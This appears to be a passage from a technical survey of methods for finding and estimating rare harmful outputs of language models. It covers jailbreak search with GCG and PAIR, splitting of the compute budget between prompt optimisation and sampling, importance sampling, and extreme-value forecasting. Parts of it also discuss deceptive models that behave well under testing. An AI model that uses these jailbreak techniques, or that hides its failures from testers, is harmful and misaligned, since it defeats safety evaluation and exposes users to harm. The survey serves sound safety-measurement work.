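At each cut, the program looks for the set with the highest value of

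average quality + λ · average distance between pairs.

Quality is the typical probability of a response's tokens, which keeps out gibberish. Distance is the angle between the responses' embeddings, and λ, set to 64, weights variety. Finding the best set would take too long, so the program adds one response at a time, which guarantees at least half the best possible value.

The method selects responses without a judge. It relies on refusals resembling one another and harmful answers differing from them, so selecting for variety keeps some of the harmful answers. It could therefore keep a kind of failure that a judge would miss, although a judge still has to count the successes at the end.

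Hajra and colleagues tested four Llama 2 and Qwen models on 100 prompts from each of four benchmarks. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) per scenario, where each prompt is a scenario. Diverse beam search is an older method that penalises parallel responses for sharing words.

| Finished responses per prompt | Independent sampling | Diverse beam search | Diverse population sampling |
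|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 45% | 43% | 83% |
| 64 | 70% | 61% | 96% |

The budgets in each row are equal only in the number of finished responses. If every response runs to its full 512 tokens, the 16-response version generates about 94,000 tokens per prompt, enough for 184 independent responses. Independent sampling reached 70% with 64 responses and about 96.5% with 1,024, so with 184 it might well match the new method's 83%. The 64-response version uses as many tokens as 208 independent responses and does about as well as 1,024 of them, so its advantage is more convincing. Its measured running time was 8% to 29% of that for 1,024 full responses, whereas 64 independent responses would ideally take about 6%. But when people have to read every response, the number of finished responses is the right budget to compare.

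The unsafe responses were also more varied. On Qwen2.5-7B, their mean embedding distance was 0.36 to 0.55, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.22 to 0.32 for independent sampling. The method selects for embedding distance, so it was likely to do well on this measure, but the responses also shared less wording, which it doesn't select for.

Hajra and colleagues then trained a model to avoid the unsafe responses each method had found. The model's ASR per scenario over 64 draws fell from 75% to 24% with responses from diverse population sampling, and to 36% with those from independent sampling. Diverse population sampling usually found more unsafe responses per prompt as well as more varied ones, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety either.

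Repeated sampling can miss harmful responses when a target almost never gives them. On Qwen3-32B, 1,024 independent responses per prompt included a harmful one for only 56% of the prompts in one benchmark, and diverse population sampling with 64 responses per prompt found one for 43%. Adding a short, well-known phrase to each prompt made harmful responses more common. With the phrase, 64 responses from either method were enough to find one for at least 99% of the prompts, while greedy decoding found one for 64%.

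### Optimising the prompt or sampling more responses

An attacker with a fixed computing budget can spend it on improving the prompt or on drawing more responses to the prompt it has. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, studied how to divide it. If the attack takes T optimisation steps and draws n responses, the budget B requires

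T · (cost of a step) + n · (cost of a response) ≤ B.

Across five attack methods, one optimisation step took between 35 and 392 times as much computing as one 256-token response. For GCG, which optimises a string of symbols added to the prompt, the ratio was 92. Yet attacks of this type usually use nearly all their computing for optimisation and then test the final prompt with a single greedy response.

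Another GCG step is worthwhile if it raises the probability of finding a failure with the remaining draws. While failures are rare, the probability of finding one in n draws is about n·f(x). If 1,000 draws remain, a step leaves 908, so it must raise f(x) by more than about 10% to be worthwhile. If only 100 remain, it leaves eight and must raise f(x) more than twelvefold. It therefore makes sense to optimise first and sample afterwards, provided that the attacker stops optimising while enough draws remain.

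Beyer and colleagues ran the attacks on four small open-weight models, two of them with special defences, using 100 harmful requests. They saved the prompt from every optimisation step and drew many responses to each, so they could later compare ways of dividing compute between optimisation and sampling. Stopping optimisation much earlier and drawing 100 to 200 responses usually matched the original attacks with the least compute. Drawing all the responses at the end worked about as well as spreading them over the steps.

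With the same amount of computing, adding samples raised the ASR per scenario by up to 37 percentage points. Some attacks needed up to 100 times less computing to reach the same ASR. *Tail-aware Adversarial Attacks*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the largest gain as 48 points in its abstract but 35 and 47 elsewhere, so the later version's 37 is safer to use. In the earlier version, the reduction in computing on Llama 3.1 8B varied widely by attack: 137-fold for GCG, 9-fold for AutoDAN and less than 3-fold for PAIR.

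Sampling more responses also changed which model looked safer. After 250 GCG steps, the attack succeeded on 20% of requests for Gemma 3 1B and 37% for Llama 3.1 8B when one response was sampled. With 50 responses, the rates were 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama.

Part of the explanation is that optimisation often achieved little. When Beyer and colleagues drew 50 responses at every step, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR clearly improved on their first prompts. Even GCG mainly reduced refusals, and the share of non-refusals that were seriously harmful barely changed. Much of the success of some attacks that seem to improve their prompts may therefore come from sampling a new response at every step.

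This suggests choosing prompts by their results over many responses. In one experiment, Beyer and colleagues used GCG to find prompts that made the target's first token unpredictable, instead of prompts that made the target agree to the request. On Llama 3.1 8B, the unpredictability prompts had a lower attack success rate than the agreement prompts with one response (29% compared with 37%) but a slightly higher rate with 50 (84% compared with 79%).

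All the targets had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the benefit may differ on larger models. If a target fails on a prompt once in a million responses, sampling 200 responses will almost certainly find no failures, so the attacker has to improve the prompt first.

### From finding failures to estimating their probability

None of these searches measures how often users would get the harmful response. Diverse population sampling deliberately keeps unusual responses, so the harmful share of its finished responses does not estimate f(x).

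Plain sampling does give an estimate, but at a high price. If a failure has probability p, the standard error after n draws, as a fraction of p, is

√((1 − p)/(np)).

Estimating a failure probability of 0.0001 with a 10% relative error takes about a million draws, which contain about 100 failures. For a probability of one in a billion, the same relative error takes about 100 billion draws.

Importance sampling draws from a different model, called the proposal, in which the failure is common. Let t(y) be the probability that the target gives response y, s(y) the probability that the proposal gives it, and j(y) the judge's verdict, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The derivation has three steps:

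1. The probability to estimate is the total probability of all failing responses, p = Σ t(y)·j(y).
2. Multiplying and dividing each term by s(y) changes nothing, so p = Σ s(y)·[t(y)/s(y)]·j(y).
3. This sum is the average of [t(y)/s(y)]·j(y) over responses drawn from the proposal.

The ratio w(y) = t(y)/s(y) is the weight of a response. A response that the proposal gives 1,000 times as often as the target has a weight of 0.001. The tester draws n responses from the proposal, adds up the weights of those that fail and divides by n:

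p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(yᵢ)·j(yᵢ).

The estimate is unbiased for any proposal that gives some probability to every failing response the target can produce. This means that the estimate equals p on average over repeated runs, though a single run can be badly wrong.

### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

Suppose a target has two kinds of failure, A with probability 0.00002 and B with probability 0.00008, for a total of 0.0001. For simplicity, each kind is a single response. The table compares three proposals, each of which produces a failure about half the time.

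| Proposal's probability of A | Proposal's probability of B | Weight of A | Weight of B | Draws for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 100 |
| 50% | one in a million | 0.00004 | 80 | 64 million |
| 50% | 0 | 0.00004 | – | impossible |

The first proposal keeps A and B in the same ratio as the target. About 500 of 1,000 draws fail, so the estimate is 500 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.0001. A hundred draws from this proposal give an estimate as accurate as a million draws from the target.

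The second proposal almost never produces B, so a run of 1,000 draws has a 99.9% chance of containing none. The estimate is then about 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. About one run in 1,000 contains a B and gives an estimate of about 0.08, which is 800 times the true value. These rare overestimates bring the average across runs to exactly 0.0001, so the method is unbiased even though almost every run is wrong. In a typical run all the failures have the same small weight, so the weights don't reveal the error. The third proposal never produces B, and its estimate settles at 0.00002 however many draws the tester makes.

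Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. With n draws, the squared relative error is on average

(1 − r + D)/(n·r),

where r is the share of the proposal's responses that fail, and D measures how unevenly the proposal covers the target's failures. D is zero if the proposal's failures have the same mix as the target's. For the second proposal in the table it is about 320,000, which makes importance sampling 64 times as expensive as plain sampling. A proposal that fails often is therefore useful only if it also fails in the ways the target does. An attacker's mode collapse hides some kinds of failure, and a collapsed proposal also makes the total look too small.

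Even coverage is harder for long responses, because a response's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the target gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the proposal does, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, measured the error that results when a proposal misses failures. They applied Angell and colleagues' method to toxic stories from a very small story-writing model. At the toxicity threshold the proposal was built for, the average estimate was within about 3% of the reference. They then lowered the threshold to include milder stories and reused the same draws. The estimate was 0.00012, while the reference was 0.00029. The proposal had concentrated on the most toxic stories, so it missed more than half the probability of the wider category.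 A developer who broadens a safety policy could underestimate the failure rate in the same way.

### Less safe versions of the target as measuring devices

Angell and colleagues use a less safe version of the target as the proposal, solely for measurement. The weights convert its failures back into the target's failure rate. The program tests a range of settings on a tenth of the requests and picks the one with the lowest estimated error, because the least safe version possible would produce harmful answers that the target would hardly ever write. The program can also mix in some of the target's own probabilities so that no response is impossible, but a kind of failure can still be too rare to turn up.

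The tests covered the same five models and 313 requests. With 1,000 draws per request, most of the method's estimates were close to the rates from 10,000 plain draws. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer draws than plain sampling, and 500 draws were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.0001. At that rate, 500 plain draws would contain no failures 95% of the time. The method also reduced the estimation error for two other kinds of failure, flattery and made-up facts, on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The benefit was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

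The reference rates are too rough to show whether the smallest estimates are accurate. When 10,000 draws contain ten failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.0018. If the true rate were 0.0001, more than a third of requests would produce no failures in 10,000 draws, and the comparison leaves those requests out. The remaining reference rates would be 58% too high on average. The method also returns values as low as 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of plain sampling could confirm.

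Liu and colleagues got much less accurate results when they tested importance sampling on three prompts with Llama-3.1-8B. The true failure rates were 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%, and the average estimates from runs of 1,024 draws were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. A single run of plain sampling with the same number of draws has standard errors of about 19%, 16% and 62%, so importance sampling made the estimates worse. But the proposals produced failures in only 0.4% to 2.3% of draws, hardly more often than the target and sometimes less often. Liu and colleagues made the comparison to promote a rival splitting method, and it shows how importance sampling performs with a poor proposal, not necessarily with a well-tuned one.

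### Events as rare as one in a billion

Yang and colleagues wanted to check estimates at much lower probabilities, so they chose events whose true rates they could compute. In most of their 319 events, a particular token appears within the next 10 to 50 tokens. A language model assigns a probability to that token at every step, even when it draws a different one. The researchers added up these probabilities over ordinary continuations, stopping when the token first appeared, and got precise reference values for events as rare as one in a billion. Hardly any of the events are safety failures. The closest are texts that a simple classifier rates as profane.

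Their method, Iterative Unalignment, retrains a copy of the target as the proposal. Training makes the copy more likely to produce the event, with a drift penalty to limit mode collapse. The program adjusts the penalty according to how uneven the weights are. This adjustment depends only on responses that the copy produces, so the penalty doesn't guarantee that the copy covers every way the event can happen.

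Yang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with 2.6 billion. They measured error as the number of orders of magnitude that 95% of estimates stayed within. For 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, this error averaged 1.17 orders of magnitude with 128 draws, or a factor of about 15. For 50-token texts and events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million, getting within a factor of ten took about 1,100 draws, compared with 92 million plain draws. Even including the computing used to train the proposal, the method needed more than 800 times less computing than plain sampling.

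For more common events, training takes more work than it saves. The next table covers events in which GPT-2 writes three given words in a given order within ten tokens. It gives the number of draws needed for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten.

| Event probability | Plain draws | Draws from the proposal | Saving in computing, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02-fold |
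| 0.0001 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.4-fold |
| 0.00003 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4-fold |
| 0.000006 | 521,040 | 512 | 8-fold |
| 0.000001 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35-fold |

A saving below one means the whole procedure took more computing than plain sampling. At a probability of 0.0001, it took more than twice as much, even though it needed 113 times fewer draws.

Events that can happen in more ways were harder to estimate. When the three words could appear in any order, the proposal had to cover every order, and the largest reduction in draws was 196-fold, compared with 2,090-fold for a fixed order. Gemma-2 also needed about four times as many draws as GPT-2 for single-token events of similar rarity. Both results suggest that real safety failures may be hard to estimate, since a large model can usually produce them in many ways. Training also needs a score that rises as a response gets closer to the failure.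 For a single-token event, the token's probability can serve as the score. For a failure such as an agent deleting the wrong files, someone has to design the score, and the estimate may miss any way of failing that the score ranks low.

### Extrapolating from mixed models

A different approach, from May 2026, uses no weights. It mixes the target with a less safe version in varying proportions and measures how often each mixture fails, using only mixtures that fail less than half the time. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate and extends the line to the unmixed target. If mixtures containing 40%, 60% and 80% of the target fail in 10%, 1% and 0.1% of responses, the estimate for the target itself is 0.01%.

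The test used Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, and harmful requests that it had refused 100 times out of 100. Some of these requests drew at least one harmful response in 100,000 tries and others drew none. The task was to tell the two groups apart, scored by the chance that a randomly chosen request from the first group gets a higher estimate than one from the second. Extrapolation did as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses.

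It also did better than importance sampling, but that comparison used the less safe version as the proposal, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues recommend. The 30-fold saving can't be compared with their 10- to 20-fold saving either, because the 30-fold figure measures how well the method ranks requests. A method can rank requests perfectly and still estimate every probability ten times too low, and the test doesn't measure that error.

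Extrapolation is biased whenever the true trend isn't a straight line, and more responses don't remove the bias. Like importance sampling, it can also miss kinds of failure that the less safe version never produces. If that version never produces failures of kind B, adding more of it makes A more common but not B. The line then gives an estimate of 0.00002, the probability of A alone, and misses the other 0.00008.

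These estimates all require the target's token probabilities and a less safe version of the target, so they suit developers and people who test open-weight models. Outsiders who can only send prompts still have to rely on plain sampling.

### How much the wording matters

Even an accurate estimate applies only to one exact prompt. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each of 309 of their requests in 25 ways, keeping the meaning without trying to make the requests more effective. The estimated failure probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it was about one in eight million for the original wording and 28% for the worst rewording. The first figure is too small to check, but plain sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates soon drew harmful responses. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence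 about other wordings that users might choose.

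## Rare failing prompts in a population of inputs

Knowing one prompt's failure probability isn't enough to estimate how often users will encounter failures. Estimating that rate, μ, requires a population, meaning a stated distribution q that the prompts come from. A developer can't estimate μ from a list of successful attacks, however varied, because the list doesn't include how many similar prompts exist or how often people send them. Plain sampling from the population can provide an estimate, but requires too many draws when failures are very rare.

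### Estimating failures that nobody can find

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that developers need to estimate the risk of some failures without finding an example. It focuses on behaviour so harmful that it must never happen in the real world. Training a model on the failures that a red team finds may not prevent such behaviour, because users may try inputs that the red team never considered, and attackers may search with more resources. A model might also behave well on purpose when it suspects that it is in training. In all these cases the red team may find nothing, and the developer can't tell whether the model has no failures or too few to find.

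The Alignment Research Center proposes treating the red team as a random process that produces inputs, and estimating the probability that it succeeds. Suppose a detector flags an action only if it is extreme in 20 respects at once. If each extreme has a probability of 1 in 100 and all are independent, the probability that all 20 occur together is 10⁻⁴⁰. No search would find such an input, but multiplying the probabilities still gives an estimate.

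Even a rough estimate could help detect a deceptive model. A harmless model is very unlikely to produce a complicated catastrophic plan by chance, while a deceptive one may occasionally mistake a test for the real world and act on its plan. The estimate can reveal this difference only if the detector's false alarms are rarer than those mistakes, and the Center doesn't yet know how to build such a detector.

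### Importance sampling against activation extrapolation

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the idea on language models with one, two and four layers. They used a harmless stand-in for failure, which occurred when the model rated a chosen token as the most likely next one. They used eight populations of inputs, such as random hexadecimal characters or English words, and drew every token independently. They measured reference rates with about 4.3 billion draws per population and model, then picked 256 target tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

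One of the two families of methods compared was importance sampling, applied here to prompts instead of responses. The program uses gradients to find which input tokens raise the target token's score, then samples those tokens more often. One version adjusts each position separately. Another changes one token at a time in a complete input, so it can take combinations of tokens into account.

The other family, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find a failing input. It records the model's activations on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the target token. The better of the two versions splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs give 4.3 billion combinations.

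Suppose a failure requires an unusual value in both parts, and each unusual value occurs in one input in 1,000. The sample contains about 66 of each, so about 4,300 combinations fail, and the estimated failure rate is one in a million, even though the recorded runs probably contained no failures. But the estimate is correct only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

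Both versions of importance sampling beat both versions of activation extrapolation. Adjusting positions separately worked better on the smaller models, and changing whole inputs worked better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in those models.

Wu and Hilton still value activation extrapolation because importance sampling doesn't work when nobody can find a failing input. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a scrambled string. Finding an input that produces one particular string is practically impossible, but the probability of getting that string is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. They also value extrapolation for training. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to training it on failing inputs, which developers already do, whereas lowering an extrapolated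 estimate could reduce failures that no red team has found.

Assuming independence can also produce large errors. The Alignment Research Center describes a network that calculates the same complicated yes-or-no value in two successive layers and outputs 1 if the results match. The network therefore always outputs 1, but a method that models each layer separately may treat the two results as independent coin flips and estimate the probability of that output as 50%.

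Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, made progress on much simpler networks, whose weights are random numbers. Their method calculates from the weights how the averages, correlations and some higher-order statistics of the activations change from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network. With as much computing as 5,695 plain samples, it estimated the probabilities of events as rare as about one in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%. Plain sampling would have an error of about 1,000% at that rarity. Trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and Wu and colleagues leave extending the method to them for future work.

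### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Splitting, also known as subset simulation, estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. Engineers have used it for over two decades to study structural failures. It needs a score that measures how close an input comes to causing a failure, and it works like this:

1. The program draws 1,000 inputs from the population and scores them.
2. It sets a threshold that the top 100 reach and discards the rest.
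3. It makes random changes to the survivors until it has 1,000 inputs again. It rejects changes that fall below the threshold, and accepts the others at rates that keep the inputs in proportion to their probability in the population.
4. It raises the threshold to the new top tenth and repeats the process until the threshold reaches failure.

If F₁, F₂, … F₆ are the events of passing each threshold and F₆ is failure itself, then

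P(failure) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(F₆ | F₅).

If splitting uses six stages, each passed with probability one in ten, the overall probability is one in a million. With 1,000 independent samples per stage, each stage's estimate has a squared relative error of 0.9/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009. These six terms add up to about 0.054, and the square root of that gives a relative error of about 23% for the overall estimate. Plain sampling needs about 18 million draws for the same accuracy, while splitting needs about 6,000.

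In practice the samples aren't independent, because each input after the first stage is a modified copy of a survivor. If 1,000 related inputs carry as much information as 250 independent ones, the squared error of each later stage rises to 0.036 and the total relative error to 43%. Errors can also carry over from one stage to the next. If they were all in the same direction, they would add up instead of partly cancelling, and even the original 23% would become 57%.

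A more serious problem arises when a run loses a whole kind of failure early. Suppose kinds A and B each account for half of all failures, but only one input in 10,000 can develop into B through small changes. If each run starts with 1,000 random inputs, about 90% of runs will start without one that can lead to B. Those runs will probably miss B and estimate half the true failure rate, however carefully they sample A. Repeating the search with new starting inputs can reveal the missing failures, but about 60% of the time, five independent runs would all miss B.

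### RARETRAP: runaway responses to random prompts

Splitting works by making small changes to inputs, which is awkward with text. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, deal with this by generating prompts from numbers. Their program, RARETRAP, draws 200 numbers from a bell curve, converts them into 40 points in the embedding space of another language model, the surrogate, and replaces each point with the nearest token. Small changes to the numbers usually change only some of the tokens. The population of prompts is therefore explicit and reproducible, but the method does nothing to make the prompts resemble ordinary requests.

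The severity score measures either how long the response is or how much it repeats itself. Both scores suit splitting because they can rise gradually. The table gives the estimated probability that a response reaches 20,000 tokens.

| Target | Target as its own surrogate | Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
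| OLMo-3-7B | 0.39% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Nemotron's measured failure rate changes by a factor of nearly 60 depending on the surrogate. When each model is its own surrogate, Nemotron's rate is about 140 times OLMo's, but with Qwen prompts it is slightly lower than OLMo's. The Qwen column is the fairer comparison because it is the only one that uses the same prompts for all five models. Eshra and colleagues describe the figures as controlled measurements for a stated population of inputs, not estimates of what users will see.

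RARETRAP needs only a model's responses, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. With the Qwen prompts, it estimated failure rates of 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude, so its low rate partly reflects the filter.

The Claude estimate took 3,700 prompts. If the samples were independent, plain sampling would need about 100,000 for the same accuracy. The saving is much smaller for common failures. For GPT-OSS with Qwen prompts, RARETRAP used 1,900 prompts, while plain sampling would need about 4,000.

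Eshra and colleagues also compared their estimates with plain sampling in four cases. In each case, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. They didn't check much rarer events and make no accuracy claims for them. Tied scores are another source of error. If 150 of 1,000 responses reach the threshold because many have the same length, but the program records the stage's probability as one in ten, the estimate comes out a third too low.

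### SCARCE: a population with a share of attackers

A jailbreak has no natural severity score like length. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, learn one from examples. They take the internal activations of Llama Guard 3 as it reads a response, compress them, and score the response by its position along the direction in which they vary most. Splitting then estimates the probability of a high score, and a correction converts this into the probability of a jailbreak:

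P(jailbreak) = P(high score) · precision / recall.

Precision is the share of high-scoring responses that are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that score high. The program needs labelled examples to measure both.

The population consists of users, a share η of whom are attackers. Wang and colleagues assume that the other users produce almost no jailbreaks, so the population's failure rate is η times the attackers' success rate. Their attackers used PAIR, an automated method that revises an attack over several turns, against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For values of η from 0.001 to 0.1, the estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average.

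That figure overstates how much we know about the true rates, because the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%. Close agreement is also easy to get if the correction and the reference rates come from the same labelled attacks, because P(high score) · precision / recall is then another way to calculate the share of jailbreaks. When the researchers applied the method to a different style of attack, the error was about 42% without new labels and 2.9% with them.

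Splitting may not be necessary here. The failures are rare mainly because attackers are rare, and a tester can sample attackers directly. Wang and colleagues calculate that plain sampling from the whole fleet would take one to ten million samples at η = 0.001. But if the attackers succeed 10% of the time, 900 independent attacks are enough to estimate that rate to within a relative error of 10%, and multiplying by η gives the rate for the fleet. Knowing η is harder, and a tenfold error in η causes a tenfold error in the fleet's rate.

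Ordinary users may also add substantially to the failure rate. With η at 0.001 and a 10% success rate, attackers cause one failure per 10,000 requests. If ordinary requests also fail once in 10,000, the true rate is about twice an estimate that counts only attackers.

The method has a clearer advantage on images. Wang and colleagues slightly altered pictures of handwritten digits and estimated how often a classifier misread them. Plain sampling and learned scores both gave an average rate of 0.40%, while standard splitting gave 0.96%. This supports learning the score from examples, although failures at this rate are common enough to estimate by plain sampling.

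### Splitting inside the model

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply splitting to activations instead of prompts. They use Wu and Hilton's models, populations and target tokens. The severity score is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, so failure begins at zero and it is easy to measure how close an activation is to failing.

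The program fits a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve to the activations that ordinary inputs produce, then generates activations from it instead of using the population of inputs. It therefore doesn't need to search for a failing prompt, a requirement that the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* identifies as a remaining weakness of ordinary splitting. But the program may count activations that no prompt can produce, or miss ones that real prompts produce. Some of its largest underestimates, especially for hexadecimal inputs, came from a poor fit in the tails.

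The best method depended on how Parulekar and Liu scored errors. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, activation splitting beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Wu and Hilton's recombination method on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted more, recombination beat splitting because its estimates are usually too high. Wu and Hilton's error measure gives a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

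Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which replaced those zeros with small positive numbers. A tester wouldn't know the true rates, so importance sampling would be less useful in practice than its 2024 win suggests.

Plain sampling with Wu and Hilton's budget would usually find nothing at these rates, so any informative estimate is an improvement. The reference rates are also noisy for the rarest events. For a one-in-a-billion event, 4.3 billion draws contain only about four cases, which gives a relative error of 48%.

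### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a small test to predict a model's behavior on many more prompts. It measures each test prompt's failure probability, f(x), which shows how dangerous the prompt is even if none of its sampled responses fails.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample grow as the sample gets bigger. The program converts each probability into a score,

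ψ = −ln(−ln f(x)),

and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln(share of prompts with a score above ψ) = aψ + b.

It then extends the line to rarer prompts. Suppose f(x) is at least 0.001 for one prompt in 100 and at least 0.01 for one in 1,000. Then −ln f falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Because the line is straight, −ln f falls by a third again each time the prompts become ten times rarer. The forecast for f is therefore 0.046 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 0.13 for the worst in 100,000.

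Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with several Claude models from 2024 as targets. They usually measured the probability of one specific harmful answer or keyword, because that takes little compute. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, where 1 means a factor of ten. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

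| Forecast | Extreme values | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest f(x) among the later prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts with f(x) above a threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of any failure, one response per prompt, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of the highest f(x) were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of all the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

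A smaller test measured useful instructions in responses sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average error for the highest f(x) was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. These failures were more common, which leaves less room for large errors.

Forecasts can also help a red team choose an attacking model. Jones and colleagues compared a cheap model that could write many prompts with an expensive one that could write fewer. Choosing by forecast was right in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

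The method needs far fewer prompts than plain sampling, but each prompt takes more work if the tester has to estimate f(x) from repeated responses. It also assumes that later prompts come from the same population as the test prompts. The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and a large service may need to extrapolate much further.

Even if the population doesn't change, a small test can miss a separate kind of failure. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always makes the target fail. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of these, in which case its ten highest scores give no sign of them. About ten would appear among 100,000 later prompts, and the highest f(x) would be 1 instead of the forecast 0.13.

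### The same failure with another score or population

Suppose a target fails only when a prompt contains six particular words, and each word appears independently in a tenth of prompts. One prompt in a million then causes a failure. If the score rises with each word, splitting works well. About 11% of prompts contain at least two of the words, 14% of those contain at least three, 8% of those contain at least four, and so on up to six.

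If the score stays at zero until all six words are present, the 1,000 starting prompts almost always tie, so the program has no basis for choosing among them and does no better than plain sampling. Extreme-value forecasting fails too, because f(x) is zero for every prompt with five or fewer of the words. Activation extrapolation might still work if the model's activations change with each word, which is a good reason to keep developing it despite its weaker results.

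The population matters just as much. The one-in-a-million rate assumes independent words, as in Wu and Hilton's experiments, but in real text, words about the same subject tend to appear together. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 concerns a subject where each of the six words appears half the time. Those prompts alone cause about 16 failures per million. The overall frequency of each word hardly changes, but the estimate that assumes independence is at least 16 times too low, and drawing more samples from a population with independent words won't correct it.

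The Alignment Research Center suggests using a population that gives every possible input some probability. A positive estimate would show that failures exist, but not how often users encounter them. Such a population may also consist almost entirely of unrealistic text. And a deceptive model could fail only on an input that testers can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that might be solved after testing. Testers could then get an estimate near zero from every population they know how to build, and they would have no score that rises as they get closer to the failure.

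Varied attacks found by red-teaming can help check the score. A tester can delete one part of a successful attack at a time and see whether the score falls gradually or drops abruptly to the level of an ordinary prompt. Splitting will probably miss kinds of failure whose scores drop abruptly. To check the population, the tester can estimate a separate rate for each group of users and recalculate the overall rate with different group sizes, as SCARCE does when it varies the share of attackers.
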